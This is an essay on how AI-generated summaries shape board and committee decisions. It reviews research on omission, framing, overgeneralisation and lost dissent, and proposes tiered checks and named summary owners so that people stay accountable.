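# Keeping people accountable for high-stakes decisions that rest on AI summaries

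## What it means to author a decision

An AI summary is a condensed version of source material, written by an AI system for someone who will use it to make a decision. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which learns from a very large body of text to produce new text. The source file is the full material behind the summary, such as the contracts, accounts and letters that describe a company for sale. Executives and company directors increasingly read the summary first, and sometimes read only the summary.

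A person still approves the decision and is accountable for it. But someone who has read a two-page AI summary of several hundred pages knows only what the summary includes, so it is unclear how far the decision is theirs.

### From the source file to the signature

Suppose a manufacturer's five-member investment committee must decide whether to buy one of the company's suppliers. The source file is 720 pages long, which is ordinary at this level. *AI use by directors and boards*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes the head of Australia's corporate regulator as saying that board packs run from 200 to 900 pages. An AI system has cut the committee's file to two pages containing 40 factual claims. If the file has even ten checkable facts per page, the summary keeps one in 180.

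Before any software runs, the seller decides which documents to show, the buyer's lawyers decide what else to ask for, and somebody decides which of those documents to load. A scanned lease that the software cannot read is left out at this last step, even if nobody intended it.

Next, a manager writes the instruction for the summary (two pages, for committee members, covering price and risks), and the system's output determines which 40 facts are included, in what order and in what words. "Sales to the largest customer have fallen to 38% of revenue" and "one customer still accounts for 38% of revenue" give the same number, but the first may well reassure a reader and the second worry them. Now suppose the summary leaves out a clause on page 412 of the source file that lets that customer cancel its contract if the supplier changes hands. This is an omission error, a material fact in the source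 file that is missing from the summary. A reviewer could check all 40 claims against the file and find every one true, and the committee would still not know that the purchase puts 38% of the supplier's sales at risk.

A manager next turns the summary into a decision paper, the document the committee votes on. She picks the options, and if the paper offers "buy at the agreed price" and "do not buy", then "buy once the customer has agreed to stay" is unlikely to come up. She also decides whether members get the source file or a link that few will open. AI may be used again at this stage. Managers use it to pick out trends and tailor information to a particular board, according to AICD, and company secretaries (the officers who run a board's paperwork) edit papers with it. Some directors then put the finished paper through a tool of their own. A committee member can end up reading a summary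 of a paper that is itself based on a summary, without anyone planning it.

Sign-off is the recorded act by which the responsible person approves the decision. At this stage, that person still chooses how long to spend, which of the 40 claims to check, whom to question, and whether to refuse or attach a condition, but most of the selecting is already over. Sign-off should leave a decision record, the stored account of what that person saw, checked, doubted and decided. AI may now process this record too. For *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, Dotto (2026) held roundtables with 61 participants for the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland. The participants noted that summaries of AI meeting transcripts often lose context and nuance.

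### In the loop, accountable, author

People tend to confuse three roles in a decision that rests on AI summaries. A human in the loop is a person who must act before an AI output takes effect. The accountable owner is the one named person who answers for a decision and has the power to refuse it. The decision author is a person who has weighed the evidence, made the choice, and can give their own reasons for it. Any of these roles can exist without the other two.

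A person can be in the loop without evaluating a decision or being accountable for it. Suppose the company's software holds back each AI summary until an analyst clicks "release", which she does sixty times a day. She is in the loop because no summary reaches the committee without her. But she has formed no view on whether buying the supplier is a good idea, and nobody will ask her to answer for the purchase.

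By contrast, a head of purchasing who lets a system approve small orders automatically is accountable for those decisions but does not author them. She can halt any order and she answers for all of them, but the orders go through without waiting for her approval, and she has weighed none of them.

A person can author a decision without having any formal role in it. Suppose a deputy reads the supplier's contracts, concludes that the company should buy at a lower price, and can defend that conclusion under questioning. His chief signs the recommendation without reading it. The deputy authored the decision, but the procedure doesn't require him to do anything, and the chief will be held accountable if the purchase goes wrong.

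Software, too, can take part in a decision without being accountable for it. International Holding Company, a listed group in the United Arab Emirates, appointed an AI "board observer" called Aiden Insights in 2024 and records its contributions in the minutes. AICD points out that the observer has no vote and none of a director's legal duties.

Organisations seem to have made more progress on putting people in the loop than on settling who is accountable. Dotto surveyed about 100 governance professionals alongside her roundtables, and 46 of 73 respondents (63%) had a human-in-the-loop procedure for auditing AI-generated content. When she asked who would be legally accountable for an AI-related disclosure error, 29 of the 79 answers named the board, 28 management, 13 the chief executive and 9 the software vendor. Dotto interprets this as responsibility resting overwhelmingly with the board,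 which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports similar confusion among top executives about who owns AI decisions, citing a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer.

AI summaries become troubling when a committee chair is in the loop and accountable for a decision but is not its author. She reads the two-page summary, finds the recommendation sensible and signs. If someone later asks why the company bought the supplier, she can repeat its reasons, but she cannot say how she weighed the cancellation clause, because she never saw it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes this outcome more likely, but even a chair without that bias cannot weigh a clause she was never shown.

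Authoring a decision does not require reading the whole file. If it did, hardly any large decision would ever have had an author, since no chair ever read all 720 pages. Suppose the chair asks what would make this a bad purchase, sends someone back to the customer contracts, reads the clause herself and makes the customer's consent a condition of the deal. She has authored the decision after reading perhaps fifteen pages. Authorship is therefore a matter of degree and also, uncomfortably, of luck, since she had to ask the right question. She authored the choice, but she did not select the 40 facts. The summary owner, the named person who answers for the accuracy and completeness of a summary, has to answer for those.

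Authorship is hard to observe from outside, so organisations rely on rough signs of it. One is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from what the AI output suggests. Another is whether reviewers catch seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately put into summaries as a test.

### How common the practice is

The best figures on executives' use of AI come from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, through panels run by three central banks and Macquarie University. In a typical week, 28% of the executives used no AI, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was about 1.5 hours. Among the British executives, the share of non-users fell from 45% to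 25% in less than a year.

In contrast, Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* describes a survey by Confluent, a technology company, in which 62% of 200 British chief executives and other top managers said they use AI to make the majority of their decisions. The two results could both be true, since a quick question to a chatbot takes a minute, but it is hard to picture most bosses making most of their decisions with a tool that the average British executive uses for 1.4 hours a week. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can draw very large shares of impostors, as high as 80% in one earlier estimate. They don't pay their own respondents, and the American and British panels recruit by telephone to confirm each person's position. A vendor's survey deserves little weight unless the vendor shows comparable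 checks.

Hours of personal use are also an imperfect measure of how much executives rely on AI summaries. An executive who never opens a chatbot may still read papers every week that a subordinate condensed with one.

The main board surveys of 2026 are Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, and OnBoard's annual survey.

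| Survey | Who answered | When | Who ran it | Use of AI in board work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 92 public and 14 private companies, mainly through company secretaries and lawyers | March–April 2026 | Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance | 71% at public companies did not know whether directors had used it for meetings |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | Published September 2026 | PwC, an accounting and consulting firm | 40% |
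| NHH | 777 Norwegian board members | Early 2026 | NHH, a Norwegian business school | 75% |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | Reported July 2026 | A trade magazine and the Diligent Institute, an arm of a board-software vendor | 82% |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals | Closed June 1, 2026 | OnBoard, a board-software vendor | 92% of directors |

The two highest figures come from surveys backed by a software vendor, which is a reason for caution, but part of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025) reprints PwC's 2025 question, which asked how "your board" was using AI "in its oversight role". The Diligent survey asked directors about any use of their own, and Morrison (2026), in *AI*, lists learning about unfamiliar technical topics among the most common uses.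 A director who looks up a technical term on a chatbot therefore counts as a user in the Diligent survey but perhaps not in PwC's. The Norwegian figure does not come from a vendor but is probably still too high, because respondents chose to take part and 57% of them use AI every day, as NHH acknowledges.

The figures for summarising are lower. About 30% of directors in the Diligent survey had used AI to summarise board books or meeting materials, and 40% in the Norwegian survey reported using it for pre-reading and summarising. About a third of directors seems a reasonable guess, though the samples lean towards people who like the technology. That estimate doesn't count directors who read papers that management had already condensed with AI.

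Deloitte's result is in some ways the most informative, because its respondents assemble board packs and keep the minutes. Nearly half of the public companies (47%) did not expressly support AI in board work, so any use by their directors happens without approved tools. Only 8% had set any expectation that a person would review AI output or check it against sources. If the company secretary doesn't know whether directors read the pack or a chatbot's version of it, the decision record cannot show it either. When PwC asked directors to pick up to three AI risks that most concerned them as board members, 35% included overreliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgment.

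### What changes when the summariser is a machine

This problem predates AI. Analysts and chiefs of staff have long summarized files for busier people, and they leave things out, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because they want the deal to go through. AICD cites two Deloitte studies, from 2004 and 2007, that found a mismatch between the information directors said drove company performance and the information they received. An analyst who expects a bonus when the purchase closes may well write a worse summary than a language model would, although someone with a stake in the purchase may have written the model's instructions.

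AI makes condensing documents easier, so people do it to more of them, at more stages, including documents they would once have read. AI prose is also equally smooth whether or not the facts behind it are sound. Weak spots in a tired analyst's draft tend to show, in a vague sentence or a query in the margin, whereas participants in Dotto's roundtables described AI outputs that "sound great from top to bottom" and still contain fabrications. The chair can also ask an analyst what he left out and why, and watch him hesitate. If she asks the AI system the same question, it generates a new text that may not match how the summary came about.

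The last difference is that many readers can rely on one system. Suppose each of the five committee members had an analyst with a one-in-five chance of missing the cancellation clause. If the analysts erred independently, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If the members instead share one summary with the same chance of omitting the clause, they all miss it one time in five. Real analysts share training and habits, so the true gap is smaller. Asking each member to make a separate AI summary would not necessarily restore the analysts' independence, because the members may all use the same tool. NHH reports that 91% of the Norwegian board members who named the tool they use named ChatGPT.

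## How a summary shapes a decision

An AI summary can change how a committee votes on a supplier even if every sentence in it is true. The vote can depend on which facts the summary includes (selection), how it words them (framing), how broad its claims are (overgeneralisation), which doubts and disagreements it leaves out, and what it puts first. These effects can build up when someone summarises the summary.

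Most studies measure either how AI summaries differ from their sources or how AI text changes readers' answers, but not both. None of the experiments below tested executives, directors or officials, so any claim that a summary changed a committee's vote is partly inference.

### Selection

The cancellation clause in the source file reads "The customer may end this agreement on 30 days' notice if control of the supplier changes." The summary reads "The supplier has a five-year contract with its largest customer." This sentence is true, but it will probably leave a committee member less worried about losing the customer than if the summary had not mentioned the contract.

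Selection is hard to spot in a single summary because the reader has nothing to compare it with. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) created a comparison by using a language model to rewrite 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in London, changing only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions of each description, so any systematic difference between the summaries for men and women had to come from the summarising model.

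Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between its summaries about men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, usually about their medical history, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" described men. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. When the same notes described a woman, the summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman also checked whether the models had made up the extra illnesses and found 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came mostly from omissions in the women's summaries. Care managers allocate services by need, so a woman whose needs are less visible could get less help. However, no care manager took part in the study, and both models were small models from 2024.

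In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, some had one that stressed benefits, and some had one that stressed harms. Readers' attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the side the summary stressed (d = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average reader of a benefit summary was more favourable than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. Harm summaries also shifted what people intended to do (d = 0.21) and which policies they supported (d = 0.23). For benefit summaries, those two effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

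A shift of that size would not change most committee members' votes. But a committee of five can split three to two, and then one undecided member is enough to change the outcome.

### Framing

A summary can frame facts differently without changing them. Suppose a supplier's delivery log reads "94% of orders arrived on time" and the summary reads "customers waited for late deliveries on 6% of orders". An experienced purchasing manager would probably treat the two as the same, but someone skimming the page between meetings may not.

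Language models fairly often change the tone of a text when they summarise it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the models and the two kinds of text.

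These changes in tone are less serious than they sound, because positive texts rarely became negative or the reverse. Usually a neutral text acquired a tone, or a positive or negative text lost one. Loss of tone may be the bigger worry for a committee, since between 9% and 13% of the news interviews went from negative to neutral, and a toned-down warning is easy to miss. The models were old or small even by 2025 standards (GPT-3.5, Phi-3-mini and two small versions of Llama), and Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of tone would affect readers but didn't test this on any.

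People also frame events when they summarise them, so it is useful to compare AI summaries with human ones. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC News articles. For one article, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. One system's summary described a country "hit by a growing scandal". Three language models voted on whether each summary contained this kind of framing, and Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the totals using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled.

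About 53% of human-written summaries of political stories were rated as framed, as were 31% of those of health and science stories. The larger models often exceeded those rates, and in politics nearly all of them did. Smaller models often fell below the human rate, but partly because their summaries were poor. These percentages are approximate. The adjustment counts each summary that the three models classified as framed as 0.778 of a framed summary and every other summary as 0.163, so no system could score below 16.3% or above 77.8%. The most useful result for a company may be that models given extra training on this kind of news summary framed less than the same models without it.

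Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, tested how AI text affects people's answers. They use "rhetorical misalignment" to describe cases where the way a model presents information leads people to worse decisions than the information itself would support. The loss is the average payoff a perfectly rational reader would get from a text minus the average payoff real readers get from it.

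In one study, 162 people recruited online who reported medical training or clinical experience were given about six questions each from the United States medical licensing exam. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. On average across the models, they changed 27.58% of their answers. Of all answers, 2.81% went from right to wrong and about 17% from wrong to right. The rest of the changes were from one wrong answer to another.

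Participants changed 27.58% of their decisions after reading the AI analyses, but the experiment could not separate the effect of wording from that of the new facts and reasoning in the analyses. Participants' explanations suggest that wording and emphasis played some part. One participant had correctly reasoned that a patient with earwax needed no further action because he could hear well, then changed the answer after the AI analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the coded explanations, participants seemed to defer to the AI as an expert source.

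Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of wording only in a simulation. Each model presented the same pool of facts, and another language model played two deciders, a rational one and one with typical human biases. If the two disagreed, the wording had presumably misled the biased one. They disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 wrote the text and on 14.6% when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did. When the models could also choose their own facts, the rate for GPT-5.1 rose to 9.9%. A language model told to be biased is a rough stand-in for a person, but the increase suggests that with a strong model, the choice of facts poses a greater risk to a committee than the phrasing.

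### Overgeneralisation

A quality report in the source file reads, "In the two plants we audited in March, fewer than 1% of parts were defective." In the summary, this becomes "The supplier's defect rate is below 1%." The supplier has five plants, and nobody audited the other three.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for claims broader than their source in ten models' 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a claim as broader if it dropped a quantity or a limit on who it applied to, changed a finding from past to present tense, or turned a description into advice. One abstract reported that an operation on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical option. DeepSeek's summary described it as a safe and effective treatment. Some of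 the changes they counted are milder, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated", which wouldn't mislead many readers.

Summaries by three of the newer models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) contained broad claims more often than the original abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the instruction. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by experts for a medical journal's digest service. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the AI versions. In their abstract, they describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds (the share of summaries with a broad claim divided by the share without) grow faster than probabilities when an outcome is common.

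Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overly broad claim, compared with simply asking for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they speculate that it resembles the way people told not to think of something end up thinking of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. It overgeneralised in 8 of 100 summaries with the accuracy instruction and 14 of 100 without it. So the manager who adds "be accurate" to her request for the supplier summary can't assume that it helps.

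These tests ended in March 2025, and companies now have newer models, but there is some sign that the tendency persists. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with scientists and laypeople. ChatGPT-5's answers favoured unqualified general statements for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disfavoured them. The study surveyed preferred phrasing, so it doesn't show how often the model overgeneralises in actual summaries.

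### Lost doubt and dissent

The notes of a site visit read, "The plant manager thinks the new line will probably open in October, but the chief engineer says the foundations won't be ready." The summary reads, "The new line will open in October." It omits the plant manager's "probably" and the chief engineer's objection.

Doubt expressed in speech seems easy to lose in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) studied transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine and found that summarising them removed conversational expressions of uncertainty. Formal expressions increased slightly, but by less than the conversational ones fell. People on a site visit or a call with management rarely use formal hedges, and are more likely to say "I think so" or "we should be all right". If a model drops those words as filler, the summary will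 make the speaker sound surer than he was.

Writing may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in abstracts of machine-learning papers and found 22.8% fewer after language models came into use. This is indirect evidence at best, because nobody knows which abstracts had AI help, and the field itself changed over the same years.

A summary can also lose a dissenting view because few people hold it. If 38 of 40 employees say the machines run well and two say that one press is about to fail, the summary will sound reassuring, even though those two may be the only ones who work on that press. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise two sets of 1,000 opinions from Americans, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing people who described their own view as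 a minority one. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries could suppress minority views even when their overall meaning was close to the source's, so similarity to the source is not enough to show that a summary represents those views.

A summary that leaves out dissenters can also make a dispute look milder than it is. Govers and others reported in 2026 that AI summaries led readers of polarised social media threads to think the threads were balanced. Showing readers what percentage of commenters agreed made them conform more to the majority. A summary that recorded "38 of 40 employees are satisfied" might therefore make readers more likely to overlook the failing press than one that left the numbers out.

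### Position

The first draft of the summary opens with "The price is 12% below that of comparable deals" and ends with "The main warehouse lease expires in eight months." The second draft swaps these sentences. A committee member who reads about the low price first may treat the lease as a detail to sort out later, while one who reads about the lease first may see the low price as a warning.

Models do not draw evenly on a long source, so the position of a passage can affect how well the summary covers it. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and found that 5.94% of summaries were markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. That is uncommon, but their texts were short compared with the supplier's 720-page file. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) points out that a speaker in a debate can get less space because of when she spoke. The supplier's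 cancellation clause is on page 412, in the middle third of the file, so whoever arranges the documents has some influence on the summary.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how the order in which people read an AI summary and customer reviews affects their view of a product. They asked 278 adults in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. After each step they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features.

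The summaries moved people's ratings in the expected direction, but the size of the shift depended on the summary's tone and whether it came before or after the reviews. According to the published estimates, a negative summary lowered the average rating by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.6 when it came after. A positive summary raised the rating by 0.3 points before the reviews and 0.2 after them. Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because the seller's descriptions probably left ratings with more room to fall than to rise. Xu and colleagues found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between summaries that stressed harms and those that stressed benefits.

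The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came before or after the summary. When the two conflicted, people sided with the reviews. A bad first impression from an AI summary can therefore be reversed, as long as the reader then reads the underlying material.

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the sources by helpfulness. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%, nearly twice as often. That ratio is uncertain because the paper gives roughly the same percentage for cases in which the summary had more influence but participants ranked the reviews higher, which should be a smaller group. Helpfulness also differs from influence, since a shopper can find a summary unhelpful and still be put off by it. Even so, if a chair says afterwards that she "didn't really rely on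 the summary", that is weak evidence about whether it affected her.

Position mattered less on search pages. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but position made no clear difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

### Summaries of summaries

The source file contains the sentence "Both of the supplier's next-largest customers told us they would probably stay, though neither would put it in writing." An analyst's AI summary turns this into "Other major customers have indicated that they intend to stay." A manager then uses AI to draft the decision paper from that summary, and the sentence becomes "Customer retention is not a concern." Neither change looks outrageous when compared only with the version before it.

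None of the experiments described here summarized a summary, so the claim that losses compound is an inference from single rounds. If each round has a one-in-five chance of dropping the words "neither would put it in writing", and the rounds are independent, the words survive three rounds about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The rounds probably aren't independent, because a second summary is more likely to drop a qualification that the first moved into a subordinate clause.

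When a summary is summarised again, errors build up if most of them go in the same direction. Changes of tone go in several directions, so a second round will sometimes undo the first. Overgeneralisation is much more common than its opposite. Given a plain request to summarise 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 and narrowed those of 3, while Llama 3.3 70B broadened 71 and narrowed 2. More rounds will therefore mostly make claims broader.

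A second round may also make readers feel better informed than they are. In the shopping experiment, 89.3% of participants' comments indicated that they had enough information when the summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. When a committee member reads the decision paper and then an AI summary of it, the two documents agree because the summary was made from the paper.

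### Where AI text helped

In the medical exam experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% without AI to 57.5% with it. Every model had a positive net effect, from 7 percentage points for one of the small Llama variants to 23 for GPT-5.1. No participant who read an analysis by Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a right answer to a wrong one. On average, about six answers improved for each one that got worse.

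Some of that gain may have come simply from thinking again, since the experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. Even when the model was wrong, participants corrected 17.4% of their initial mistakes. But they corrected 36.4% when the model was right, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to a second look. On these numbers, a company that banned AI text to avoid the harmful 2.81% would have made its decisions worse.

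Summaries also save time, which is why most people use them. In *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026), users spent 58.6 seconds on product reviews in no particular order and 34.7 seconds on a personalised summary. The share who said they would buy the product was 31% with the unordered reviews, 59% with reviews ranked to suit the user but not summarised, and 76% with the summary. If the summary had only saved time, about the same share should have said yes. Users may have found what they needed faster, or they may have seen less of what would have put them off. The purchase figures fit either explanation. A committee that gets through its papers 40% faster and approves more of them should ask whether its members are finding what they need faster or seeing fewer reasons to refuse.

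Without an AI summary, decision-makers would still rarely read the source carefully. Rickman notes that care records can span decades, that no practitioner can review all of them, and that people have come to avoidable harm because staff did not know about important details in their records. The committee won't read 720 pages either, so a summary that mentions the cancellation clause would improve its decision. Distortions common in one model can also be undetectable in another, as the results for Llama 3 in the care notes and Claude in the science summaries show.

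### From shoppers to executives

The people in these experiments differ from members of a board or an investment committee in what they know, what is at stake for them and what material they have.

| Experiment | Readers | Task | What they had besides the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 162 online participants who reported medical training or experience | Answer medical exam questions | The full question and their own first answer |
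| Wang and colleagues | 278 adults in an American online panel | Rate four products for a friend | The seller's description and four customer reviews |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 participants in an online experiment | Give their views on four health issues | The rest of a mock search page |

Executives have some protection that these readers lacked. They answer for the result, they can question the people who prepared the papers, and they often know the business. Knowledge seems to help, since Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue. But Morrison reported that directors often turn to AI for the technical topics they don't know. Trust in AI also increased the effect of those summaries, and an executive who has chosen to use a tool presumably trusts it more than the average person.

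The availability of the source worries me less for shoppers than it should for boards, because shoppers had it on the screen.

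## Choosing the decisions and naming the owners

An organisation can't give every decision the care that buying a company needs. *Effective board reporting*, a guide published in July 2026 by the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland with the board-software vendor Board Intelligence, puts the average board pack at 220 pages, or seven to 20 hours of reading. It adds that members spend about four hours on the pack, though this figure is anecdotal. That is about 65 seconds a page. The organisation therefore has to choose which decisions get most of that time before it names owners or designs checks.

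### Sorting the decisions

The most important factors are how bad the result could be, whether the organisation could undo it, how many people it would affect, and how much of the evidence reaches the accountable owner only through AI. The owner can do little about the first three, but she can reduce the last by reading a contract herself or sending someone to read it.

The table shows one way to combine them. The cut-offs suit a mid-sized manufacturer, and a hospital or a ministry would set them elsewhere.

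| | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible result | A loss one department can absorb | A loss that upsets the year's plans, or harm to people that the company can repair | A loss that threatens the company, or lasting harm to people |
| Undoing it | Days, at little cost | Months, at a noticeable cost | Impossible, or about as costly as the decision itself |
| People seriously affected | A handful | Dozens | Hundreds or more |
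| Decisive facts that reach the owner only through AI | Few | Some | Most |
| Accountable owner | The budget holder | A named executive | A named executive or committee chair with the power to refuse |
| Summary owner | The same person | Another named person | Another named person who gains nothing if the proposal goes through |
| Least work before sign-off | Check one or two claims against the source | Read the source passages behind the decisive facts | Read those passages, have someone read the key documents in full without AI, and write down the reasons |
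| Example | Reordering packaging | A two-year haulage contract | Buying the supplier |

Severity sets the starting tier, because many trivial decisions are irreversible. A decision then moves up one tier if at least two of the next three rows indicate a higher tier. Suppose a personnel manager rejects 300 job applicants after reading AI summaries of their letters. The decision starts in the middle tier, since the company could still repair most of the harm, but moves up because it affects hundreds of people and she learns most of the decisive facts only through AI. If she reads the letters herself, it stays in the middle tier. Reading the source therefore lightens the procedure, which gives busy people a reason to do it.

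The supplier purchase belongs in the high tier on every row. Suppose the price equals two years of the manufacturer's profit. The company can't hand the supplier back, the purchase affects the staff of five plants, and the committee has two pages drawn from 720. The high tier requires someone to read the key documents in full, and the contract with the largest customer is plainly one of them. The cancellation clause on page 412 would then reach the chair even if the summary left it out. (An AI company's decision to release a new model would usually land in this tier too.)

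Dotto sorts by task instead, into automation, where AI can largely do the work; augmentation, where AI helps and a person validates the result; and fiduciary judgement, where responsibility stays with people. These categories help decide what software may do, but summarising a file would presumably count as augmentation whether the company is buying a van or acquiring a competitor. An organisation therefore needs to sort its decisions as well as its tasks.

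Sponsors in a hurry will try to avoid the high tier by calling a decision medium-stakes or splitting one large contract into five small ones, so someone else, perhaps the company secretary, should assign the tier. Putting every decision in the high tier is also a mistake, because the chair's time is limited. If each high-tier decision takes ten hours of her time and she has 120 hours a year for them, she can handle only twelve a year.

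### Decisions to keep free of AI summaries

*Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026) quotes Nicholas Davis, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, who wants leaders to ask, "Where do we deliberately choose not to use it?" Australia's Workplace Gender Equality Agency, for example, uses AI for internal work, including case management, but not for statutory decisions or compliance determinations, according to Digital Watch's *Australia's WGEA outlines AI transparency rules for internal use*. This separation may be hard to maintain in practice. If an officer consults an AI summary of a company's case file when ruling on the company, AI has influenced the ruling.

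Banning AI summaries makes most sense where the decision's owner can realistically read everything. Suppose the manufacturer is considering whether to dismiss a plant manager after a safety complaint, and the file is twelve pages of witness statements. The decision may depend on how sure each witness sounded, which a summary can easily lose. Reading the file takes only half an hour, so a summary would save little time and could lead the owner to dismiss the manager wrongly.

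Banning AI summaries makes less sense for the supplier's 720 pages, because an analyst would write the summary instead and might also miss the clause. A high-tier decision can therefore still use AI summaries, as long as people also read the documents it depends on most.

The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland suggests that organisations new to AI start with lower-stakes work, such as summaries of reports that the company secretary has already read. This is sensible because someone who knows the report can see what the summary left out.

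### One owner, a committee or a chart

Suppose the committee buys the supplier, and four months later the largest customer gives 30 days' notice under the cancellation clause. What happens next depends on who owned the decision.

If the committee chair is the one accountable owner, the board knows whom to ask. She has to explain what she checked and why she accepted a two-page summary. Knowing this beforehand probably does more good than the questioning itself. The arrangement fails if the owner lacks power over the decision. In a committee that votes by majority, three members can outvote the chair and leave her answering for a purchase she opposed. Either the chair should have a veto, or the owner should be the executive who brings the proposal and can withdraw it. A single owner is also easy to scapegoat, especially if other people picked the software and set the deadline.

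If the committee owns the decision as a body, each of its five members can truthfully say that four colleagues missed the clause too. Five people do ask more questions than one, and the group still remembers its reasons when a member leaves. But members who share ownership may each put in less effort. As an illustration, suppose each member independently has a one-in-five chance of opening the customer contracts. The chance that at least one of them does is then 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If each assumes that somebody else will look, and the individual chance drops to one in twenty, the group's chance falls to 23%. A chair who knows the job is hers would do better than that with a one-in-four chance of looking.

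Governance professionals disagree about who is responsible for AI. In Dotto's survey, 38 of 73 respondents said that only management was responsible for overseeing it, 18 named a board committee and 17 the full board. For failed AI investments, 47 held management accountable, 18 the board and 8 the chief executive, but respondents split almost evenly between the board and management on who would answer for an AI-related disclosure error. If an organisation waits until after a failure to decide who is accountable, the people deciding will probably choose whichever answer suits them.

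Many companies use a responsibility chart. The best-known kind, RACI, lists tasks in rows and marks who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for it), consulted and informed. The usual rule is one accountable person per row. For the supplier purchase, part of the chart might look like this:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which documents to load | Deal analyst | Summary owner | Lawyers | Chair |
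| Write the instruction for the summary | Manager | Summary owner | Chair | Lawyers |
| Check the summary against the source file | Second analyst | Summary owner | Lawyers | Chair |
| Decide whether to buy | Committee | Chair | Lawyers, finance | Full board |

When the customer leaves, the board can use the chart to trace the missing clause to a task and a person, but only if somebody listed the task. A chart with a single row for "prepare board paper" would not show who chose the documents, so nobody would be accountable for a contract that was never loaded. Charts also give false comfort, because a lawyer may be listed as "consulted" when she never opened the email she was sent.

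For a high-tier decision, it is probably best to use all three. The chair answers for the decision, the committee's job is to challenge her, and the chart covers the work behind the summary.

### A separate summary owner

The chart assumes that someone other than the chair answers for the summary. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland has a simpler rule: "The executive who presents the paper owns the content." One person then answers for both the facts and the recommendation, and can't blame the software for errors in either.

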